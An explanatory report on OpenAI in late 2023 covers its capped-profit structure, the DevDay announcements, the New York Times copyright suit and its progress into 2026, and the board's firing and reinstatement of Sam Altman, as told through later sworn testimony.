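# OpenAI, October to December 2023: the board crisis and its aftermath

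## What was OpenAI in late 2023, and what was it selling?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later it was probably the best-known AI company in the world, and it was controlled by a charity. On November 17, 2023, the charity's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. Between October and December OpenAI also set up a team to work on catastrophic risk, held its first developer conference, published a research paper on supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors, and drafted safety rules. The New York Times sued it in the last week of December.

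### A charity on top of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes its stated aim of advancing AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But by 2019, according to Fortune (2023), OpenAI's leaders had realized they would need to raise very large sums for their research, and they created a subsidiary to do it. The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company, which took investors' money but limited how much each investor could earn back. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their stake, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

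The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) gives the most detailed account of the resulting structure, since the newspaper's lawyers had to work out whom they were suing. It describes "a web of interrelated Delaware entities" with OpenAI, Inc., the charity, at the top. The charity wholly owned a management company, through which it controlled the businesses below. Microsoft had a minority stake in one of those businesses, OpenAI Global LLC, and the charity had the majority through a chain of holding companies. Another company further down sold ChatGPT and the developer tools. According to the Times, Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion in exchange for 75% of the profits until it had its money back and a 49% stake after that.

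What the $13 billion did not buy was a say in who ran the place. That power belonged to the nonprofit board, meaning the directors of OpenAI, Inc., who could dismiss the chief executive of the whole company and whose duty was to the charity's mission. Under the bylaws a majority of the directors could also remove any director, without notice. Investors had no vote. (OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement in October 2025, though by its own account in OpenAI's *Our structure* the charity remains in control.)

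In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three from outside OpenAI were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman (a co-founder of LinkedIn), Shivon Zilis (an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink) and Will Hurd (a former Republican congressman) left during the year, and the board did not fill their seats. With six directors remaining, a majority took four votes, exactly the number that Sutskever and the three outsiders had. On the nine-member board they would have needed a fifth vote, and nobody knows whether Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd would have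 supplied it.

Two teams at OpenAI worked on the dangers of its technology. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. On October 26 it announced the Preparedness team, which was to measure and forecast catastrophic risks from its models.

### DevDay

OpenAI sold access to its models. Individuals could pay $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, companies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, and software developers paid by the amount of text processed through an API, an interface that lets one program call on another. The New York Times, drawing on press reports, put OpenAI's revenue in August 2023 at about $80 million a month. It also cited a report of a planned tender offer, in which employees and early investors would sell their shares to an outside buyer at a set price. The sale would have valued OpenAI at nearly $90 billion.

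On November 6 the company held its first developer conference, DevDay, in San Francisco. Altman told the audience that about 100 million people used ChatGPT every week, some two million developers were building on the API, and more than 92% of the Fortune 500 used OpenAI's products. In August the company had described a similar figure as teams in over 80% of those firms, so the 92% presumably includes any company where somebody was using the products.

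The main announcement was a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, whose safety review was later disputed inside the company. According to OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023), the model's context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, was 128,000 tokens (word fragments), or more than 300 pages. Its training data ran up to April 2023. Developers could try a preview that day, and a stable version was due within weeks.

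GPT-4 Turbo was also much cheaper. OpenAI charged one cent per thousand tokens of input and three cents per thousand of output, compared with three and six cents for standard GPT-4. The gap was wider for long documents. Filling GPT-4 Turbo's window cost about $1.28, while filling the 32,000-token window of the older long-context GPT-4, a quarter of the size, cost about $1.92. Developers could now have a model read a whole contract or a small codebase in one go.

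OpenAI aimed the rest of the day's announcements at people who wanted to build on the model without much engineering. The Assistants API let developers give a model standing instructions and tools for running Python code in a closed-off environment, searching documents the developer supplied, and calling functions in the developer's own software. OpenAI would also store the conversation history, which developers had previously managed themselves. It called the API a "first step" towards "agent-like experiences". GPTs were the consumer version, customized chatbots with their own instructions and tools. The event notes *OpenAI Developer Day 2023* describe the planned GPT Store as a marketplace for finding and sharing them. The store opened in January 2024, later than planned. Days after the conference, O'Brien reported, Altman paused new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions because OpenAI lacked the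 capacity to meet demand.

OpenAI also promised, under the name "Copyright Shield", to defend customers who faced copyright claims and to pay the costs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2023), a site that tracks AI copyright suits, transcribed Altman's remarks on stage, in which he said the promise covered both ChatGPT Enterprise and the API. OpenAI limited it to generally available features of those two products, so it did not cover ordinary ChatGPT users. The promise was a sales tool, because a company wary of putting AI-written text into its products could let OpenAI carry the legal risk. OpenAI was also betting on its own reading of copyright law, which a large plaintiff challenged in court seven weeks later.

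### The New York Times's lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, in federal court in the Southern District of New York (case 1:23-cv-11195), after months of failed negotiations over payment. The case is about two kinds of copying. The first happens in training, when the developer stores a huge body of text, has the model repeatedly predict missing words in it, and adjusts the model's numerical parameters to improve the predictions. The second happens when someone asks a question. Products such as Microsoft's Bing Chat could fetch current articles from the Bing search index and give them to the model, which used them to write an answer and could closely paraphrase them even if it had never memorized them.

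To support its claim about training, The New York Times relied largely on what OpenAI and outside researchers had published. The paper's website had 333,160 entries in WebText, a dataset OpenAI built for GPT-2 in 2019, making it the fifth-largest source. For GPT-3, OpenAI used an expanded version that made up less than 4% of the available text but 22% of the training mix, because the company gave more weight to sources it considered better. OpenAI trained the model on that dataset about 2.9 times over, but on less than half of Common Crawl, a vast copy of the web. In one filtered snapshot of Common Crawl, the Times's site ranked third, behind Wikipedia and a patent database.

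Times pages were only 1.23% of the sources in a public re-creation of the GPT-3 dataset. OpenAI had published very little about GPT-4, the model it was selling, so the Times could only infer that GPT-4 had been trained on its articles. That inference seems safe enough, because in its public answer of January 8, 2024, OpenAI (2024) did not deny having used Times articles. It argued that no single source, including the Times, was significant for what its models learned.

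The suit became famous for the model outputs it included. In 2019 the Times had published an investigation of predatory lending to New York taxi drivers, which took 18 months and 600 interviews. In the complaint, the Times puts a passage from it next to text from GPT-4, and the two match almost word for word over several paragraphs. An exhibit adds more than 100 pages of examples. The Times argues that a model that can do this has copies of the articles in its parameters, and that the product can substitute for a subscription.

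The Times also complained that the models invented journalism and attributed it to the newspaper. Someone gave Bing Chat a link to a Times article on eating for heart health and asked for the 15 best foods it named. Bing Chat listed 15, including red wine, but the article contained no such list and did not mention 12 of the foods. Another model made up a Times article, dated January 2020, that linked orange juice to a form of cancer. The Times argued that these errors damaged its trademark because readers would blame the newspaper for them.

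The New York Times asked for a jury trial and billions of dollars in damages, without naming an exact sum. It also asked the court to bar further infringement and to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models, and all training sets, that incorporate its work. Taken literally, the destruction request covers the models underneath ChatGPT and most of what OpenAI had announced at DevDay. Copyright Shield protected OpenAI's customers, but OpenAI had no comparable protection itself.

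OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. A "transformative" use, which does something new with the material, is more likely to qualify. OpenAI holds that training qualifies, and also pointed out that it let publishers opt out of its web crawling. The Times did so in August 2023, too late to affect the models already on sale.

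OpenAI said the matching passages came from a rare bug, "regurgitation," and accused the Times of manipulating its prompts, often by pasting in long stretches of the articles. In a court filing the next month, it claimed that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce the results, according to Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024). The Times replied that it had used only "the first few words or sentences" of its articles, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) and Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

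"Hacking" is a strange word for the prompting shown in the complaint. In one exchange, a user says the paywall is keeping them out of an article, asks ChatGPT for the first paragraph, gets it, and asks for the next. But both sides could be right about the facts, since the prompts could be simple and still rarely work. Only OpenAI's records could show how often this happened to ordinary users, and the Times sought those records.

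OpenAI and Microsoft first moved to dismiss parts of the suit. Judge Sidney Stein explained his ruling on April 4, 2025, in an opinion that also covered suits by the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting. OpenAI had argued that the Times sued too late over copying that was more than three years old. Stein held that OpenAI had not shown that the Times knew, or should have known, about that copying more than three years before it sued. He also let the Times pursue the companies for contributing to infringement by their users. He permanently dismissed the unfair competition claim. He also dismissed the Times's claims that the companies had stripped copyright notices from its articles, but left room for it to try those again. He did not decide the central question of whether training on the articles was lawful. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion rejecting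 most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss claims* (2025) noted that Stein's views now mattered more because the courts had assigned him all the copyright suits against OpenAI.

The claim about users' infringement has probably become harder to win since then. In a 2026 case about internet providers, the Supreme Court held that a provider is not liable merely because it knows its customers are infringing. National Law Review's *Knowledge Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the provider must intend its service to be used for infringement.

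Meanwhile the two sides fought over users' chat logs. The Times first got the court to make OpenAI keep all user conversations, including deleted ones. OpenAI fought that order and says it has since restored users' control over their chats. The Times also asked for 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. Law360 reported in November 2025 that a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized conversations. OpenAI (2025) called these "private ChatGPT user conversations" in its December 10 objection, and it publicly complained of an invasion of privacy. Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, according to Law360, and OpenAI complied.

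The privacy concern is legitimate, since most of those users had nothing to do with the case. But OpenAI had told the court that "normal people" do not use its products the way the Times did, and it is hard to argue that while keeping the other side from examining how they do use them.

In September 2026 all three companies asked Stein to decide the main issues without a trial. OpenAI relies on two 2025 California rulings, in suits against Anthropic and Meta, that found training to be fair use. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times answers that the plaintiffs in those suits had not shown that the AI products competed with their work, and that a New York court should follow the Supreme Court and its own appeals court. So the dispute is now largely about whether ChatGPT replaces a newspaper. OpenAI cites studies finding that it does not. The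 plaintiffs withdrew one of their key studies after OpenAI showed that their lawyers had failed to disclose paying for it.

The US government has sided with OpenAI in the New York Times copyright case. In a brief of September 1, the Justice Department wrote that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm" (Durkin Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*). The brief does not bind the judge (Insurance Journal, 2026, *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case*). The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, has also weighed in but backs neither side. It thinks training the models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A ruling along those lines would affect OpenAI's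 search features but not its models.

Stein had not ruled by early November 2026. If he leaves any of the main questions open, a trial could follow in 2027.

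## Why did the board fire Sam Altman?

The board announced the firing on Friday, November 17, 2023, eleven days after DevDay. Its statement, quoted in DW's *Sam Altman* (2023), referred to a "deliberative review process" and gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples in the statement or in public over the following days, and for months outsiders had little information beyond leaks.

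Most of the better evidence comes from a 2024 lawsuit in which Elon Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had betrayed the charity by turning it into a moneymaking business. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted, so they questioned the people who had fired him. Sutskever gave a sworn deposition in October 2025. At the trial in Oakland in May 2026, the jury heard from Sutskever and Altman and watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023.

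Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". She said the directors had discussed a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley told the jury about "buckets of concerns" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders, and said there had been "repeated crisis events".

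The board's case is hard to judge from outside because it rests on many small incidents, most of which could have an innocent explanation. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman always had such an explanation ready. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that the four directors who fired him eventually "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

### Sutskever's memo

According to Toner, one starting point was when Sutskever came to her with his own worries about Altman. Sutskever then discussed them with all three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

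According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever sent his memo about Altman only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

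That other memo, about Brockman, probably explains why sources give different lengths for Sutskever's material. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported roughly 70 pages in their April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, while the lawyers' figure of 52 pages covers only the exhibit about Altman. If the New Yorker counted both memos, the one about Brockman would be around 18 pages. Nobody has confirmed this, and as of the deposition Musk's lawyers had not obtained the Brockman memo.

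The memo about Altman mostly described office disputes. One section concerned Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those terms. Sutskever thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright. In another section, he accused Altman of lying. When asked what the lie was, Sutskever said Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. That may well have been dishonest, but Altman may also have been a manager telling two people what each wanted to hear. Sutskever also alleged in the memo that Altman had engaged in "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave him feedback.

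Murati was the source of most of this, and possibly of every screenshot. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through the memo item by item and asked Sutskever what he had done to check it. He had written that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had told him this, describing a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever had not checked with Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has publicly denied that it fired Altman. Sutskever had also written that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him that too, and he said it "didn't occur" to him to ask Brockman about it.

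Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to colleagues including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether any director had done so, and he remembered no discussion with the others about following up. The "deliberative review process" therefore does not seem to have been very thorough. The directors talked to one another at length and read what Sutskever sent them, but there is little sign that they checked whether it was accurate.

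Still, Sutskever did not retract the memo. He confirmed at the trial that he had written it, even though he had some reason to go easy on OpenAI: he still owned a stake in the company and believed it was probably paying his legal fees. Murati also stood by the memo's substance under oath. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person", and that he had at times deceived her.

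But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She called her criticism of him "completely management related". This is awkward for the directors, because she supplied most of the written evidence but did not conclude from it that he should be fired. It is also awkward for Murati, because she was asking the board to justify a decision that rested partly on her own screenshots. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought her evidence mostly made her own story more confusing.

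Not every complaint goes back to Murati. The New Yorker also drew on memos by Amodei, who left OpenAI about three years before the firing. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz as saying the documents amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all now run competitors to OpenAI. Almost everyone who worked closely enough with Altman to judge him now has a reason to want him to look bad or good.

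### The GPT-4 Turbo review

One allegation in the memo that is specific enough to check concerns GPT-4 Turbo, the model OpenAI announced at DevDay, and the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. Sutskever titled the section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

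Altman allegedly told Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. Murati testified that she then checked with Kwon. When lawyers asked her in the deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

This is probably the most serious sworn evidence against Altman, since it comes from someone who took part in the conversation and concerns a safety procedure, but it is one person's account of what two others told her. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may have put the point differently to each of them. Sutskever could not help settle the question because he had discussed the episode only with Murati. When Eddy asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, he said "I don't know." He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review,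 though he said he had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge".

Eddy asked if he had since learned facts that changed his view. He said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

At the trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had lied about whether it needed one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Molo had asked Schizer to assume those facts, and Murati's testimony contradicts the claim that there was no review. The remaining allegation is that Altman made a false statement about legal advice. If Murati is right, he tried to get around a safety check by misquoting a lawyer, and failed because she checked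 with the lawyer.

### What the board was not told

The outside directors also had complaints that did not depend on Sutskever or Murati. The best known concerns ChatGPT. Toner testified that the board learned from social media of its release in November 2022, and Daily Journal quoted her as saying she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things". Zilis, who was then a director, also testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is close to Musk, with whom she has four children, so a jury might discount her word, but OpenAI has not really disputed the point.

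Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, replied to Toner in The Economist in May 2024, arguing that the board's not being told about ChatGPT's release was unimportant. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI's staff saw it that way at the time, and hardly anyone there expected a hit. On that view, Altman failed to mention a minor product that unexpectedly became enormous. But this does not explain why directors whose job was to supervise the release of AI systems had to find out from Twitter.

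Toner's other main example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invested in young AI companies. She said in the 2024 interview that Altman had not told the board he owned it, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman was the fund's legal owner. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund, and it moved control to someone else in the spring of 2024. Even if he stood to gain nothing, directors who rely on a colleague's independence need to know about such an arrangement, and he could easily have told them.

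Molo raised a similar omission at the trial. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect stake. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he confirmed on the stand that he holds one through Y Combinator. The four directors are not known to have relied on this omission in 2023.

Toner also said in the interview that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. If so, the directors could not tell how well those processes worked, which is close to what they meant by Altman "hindering" their work. The examples about ChatGPT and the fund are better documented. Both are failures to disclose something, so they support the claim that Altman was "not consistently candid" quite well, but they are much weaker evidence for Sutskever's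 stronger charge that he lied.

### Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a study of how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable, including through actions that are hard to fake or reverse. It favorably compared Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude, with OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT had set off a race among its competitors. Altman was angry that an OpenAI director had co-written it.

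Sutskever testified that when Toner published a paper criticizing OpenAI, he found it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported the idea, but a few weeks later he voted with her to fire Altman.

The directors' complaint is about how Altman tried to remove Toner from the board. Toner said he began lying to other board members to push her out. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that he had told directors McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley, when they asked her, called this "absolutely false". OpenAI replied that Altman remembered the conversations differently. This did more damage than a dispute over a safety committee because the directors were the people Altman had allegedly misled, and they could compare their accounts with one another, which they could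 not do with most of Murati's material.

The balance of votes on the board may have mattered too. Altman needed four votes to remove Toner. He, Brockman and Sutskever made three, so McCauley's would have been the fourth. If Altman had then replaced Toner with an ally, the remaining three critics would have been one vote short of firing him. Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures earlier in 2023 had created that majority, and Toner's removal could have ended it. On November 16, the four directors signed the decision to fire Altman.

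### Altman's answer

Altman denied the accusations in general terms. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he paused and said "I think so", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Molo named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied, misled or deceived. Altman said he was unaware of their testimony but disagreed with it. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

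The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar conclusion. OpenAI's new board hired it to investigate the firing, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

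Both sides can cite WilmerHale's findings. The firm agreed that the board could fire Altman, and a board may fire a chief executive without misconduct grave enough to require it. The firm also found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, which fits Sutskever's testimony about the memo. But the summary did not address the individual accusations, including whether Altman misquoted Kwon or misrepresented McCauley.

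A written report might have answered those questions, but WilmerHale did not produce one. Critics see this as a way of clearing Altman without leaving evidence to examine. Taylor and Summers defended the review and wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming. Sutskever told Eddy that he saw no reason to doubt the two men's independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation. The new directors did have an interest in the result. Altman had returned on the condition that the old board leave and that its replacement "would work with me", and a finding that he was a liar would have made that difficult. On the day the summary came out, Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

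The trial did not settle whether Altman was truthful either. He won in May 2026 because the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The jury therefore did not have to decide on his truthfulness, which was only a side issue in a case about what OpenAI owed Musk and the charity.

### Other explanations

Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), an OpenAI research project, was very probably not the reason the board fired Altman. None of the four main witnesses is reported to have named it as a reason, and they would probably have mentioned it if it had been one. Many people assumed in November 2023 that the board had some larger reason, and the most exciting theory involved Q*. Reuters reported on November 22 that researchers had written to the board shortly before the firing to warn about a powerful discovery. The system could reportedly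 solve grade-school mathematics problems, and some at OpenAI hoped it was a step towards AI that could reason. The Verge soon reported, from its own source, that the board had never received such a letter. The project did exist, and it appears to have contributed to the reasoning models OpenAI began releasing in 2024.

Most of the evidence is against a dispute over safety, although that explanation is more plausible. Two of the directors had a long-standing interest in AI risk, and Sutskever co-led the Superalignment team. But WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Emmett Shear, whom the board briefly put in charge that November, also wrote that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The sworn testimony is mostly consistent with both accounts, and no director described a model that Altman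 wanted to release and the board wanted to stop.

Safety still helps to explain why the directors were so concerned. McCauley testified that she doubted the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business at a time when "the stakes" were "going to get a lot higher". A board that expects its company to build dangerous systems, and learns about them mainly from the chief executive, has to be able to believe him. Commercial pace also helps to explain their concern. The ChatGPT release and the alleged attempt to skip the DSB both suggest that the company was in a hurry, but the directors objected to being kept uninformed.

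Personal conflict played a part. Sutskever believed that Altman had undermined him and set Pachocki against him, and he had wanted Altman gone long before anyone asked him for screenshots. OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, hinted at a different motive for Toner by asking about her past association with the funder Open Philanthropy and its links to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei. But Toner had only one vote, and sympathy for Anthropic on her part would not by itself explain the votes of D'Angelo, McCauley and Sutskever, who disliked her paper.

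## Why was Altman back within five days, and who governed OpenAI afterwards?

Altman learned on a video call around noon on Friday, November 17, 2023, that he was being fired, and the firing took effect a few minutes later. Sutskever then called Brockman to tell him that Altman had been fired and that Brockman had lost his own board seat. Brockman and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, quit within hours. The board made Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover.

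Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning either. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that a director should have contacted Microsoft before the board fired Altman. He said he could not get the directors to explain their reasons clearly (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

### The weekend and the letter

By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and take him back, but had let a deadline pass. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic.

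The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* gives the best account of the merger talks. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, but he remembered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Toner told the other directors about it, and they held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it", but he recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once. This is one man's memory, two years later, of a plan he disliked. If he is right, though, within two days of firing OpenAI's chief executive the directors were considering handing the company to a competitor, which suggests they had no long-term successor in mind.

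On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati and other executives wanted a new board. As interim chief executive, Murati had also rehired Altman, and D'Angelo knew it. The directors looked for someone else to run the company. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI reportedly turned them down, and Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch, accepted.

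Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages that night, according to Field. When Altman asked whether things looked good or bad, Murati replied, "Directionally very bad." She said the directors wanted a new chief executive that night, a "rando twitch guy". Altman asked why they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. In a statement that Sunday, the directors stood by the firing, saying his behavior had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company".

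On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Axios counted 745 signatures out of about 770 employees, or roughly 97%. Field gives more than 750, and Bloomberg more than 700. People were still signing during the day, which probably explains the difference.

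Murati signed first. Sutskever signed too, and apologized in public for his part in the firing.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday, November 22, Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation, which became the WilmerHale review.

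### Why the firing did not hold

Altman said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". Musk's lawyer played a clip of the interview to the jury, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Altman then clarified, when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

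Legally, nobody outside the board could remove the directors, which makes the reversal more puzzling. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the three outside directors still held three of the board's four remaining votes, since Altman and Brockman were gone. They could have refused to reinstate Altman, but they would probably have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

Microsoft's offer made this threat believable. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff was finished within 24 hours of the firing. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. The offer meant that hundreds of people could keep working together for Altman, at a company that already had access to OpenAI's technology, instead of having to find jobs separately or wait for him to raise money for a new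 company.

The offer also undercut the board's reason for holding out. Murati had told Altman that the employees' letter "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most tasks. But if he and the staff went to Microsoft, he would work on the same technology without a charity overseeing him.

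Sutskever testified that OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent, and thought she had put it even more directly than that. Explaining her reasoning to The Wall Street Journal in December 2023, Toner said a company lawyer had warned the directors that they would breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart. But OpenAI was a very unusual organization, she said, and its mission to benefit humanity came first.

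Toner's remark was a plausible reading of OpenAI's own rules. The directors owed their duty to the charity's mission, and the company had promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building AGI. Sutskever could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which Toner would be right, but his answer for that week was "definitely" no. The remark was a disastrous thing to say to people whose jobs were at stake. Toner also does not seem to have had a good answer to the problem that destroying OpenAI would have left its staff and much of its technology with Microsoft, which had no such mission.

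The directors might have kept some of these people if they had explained themselves. Khaleej Times quotes Murati's testimony that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She and Nadella both asked for reasons and did not get enough. Toner says Murati already knew the reasons because she had supplied many of them. Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner also testified that Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had helped bring about the firing.

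Toner has a point, since staff would have given more weight to a public statement from Murati than to anything a part-time director could say. But the board had made its case depend on an executive who had never agreed to defend it. Detailed examples would probably have exposed Murati as the source, which may be one reason the directors gave none.

The directors had prepared very little else. Secrecy had kept Altman from stopping the firing, but it had also kept them from sounding out the staff, Microsoft or a possible permanent successor. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the process, he said it "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way", a serious misjudgment for someone who had worked with them for years. Altman, meanwhile, was working from his house in San Francisco with lawyers, a communications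 consultant and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb.

Murati gave a similar account in *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg. She said there had been no transition plan, and that in hindsight she would have "paused more" to understand what the plan was. Asked what would have happened had she not acted, she said, "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded." She has an obvious interest in this version, because it presents her apparent change of sides as a rescue. But Nadella also testified that he had feared a mass departure.

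The influence of money is harder to judge. Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and The Information reported that the firing had put it at risk. Employees who had been about to sell shares for life-changing sums had a strong reason to want the firing reversed, but there is little direct evidence of how many signed the letter for that reason. The letter discussed the company's mission and the board's conduct, but employees motivated by money would have written about the same things. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity. Money probably mattered mainly because it gave people with no strong feelings about Altman a reason to sign.

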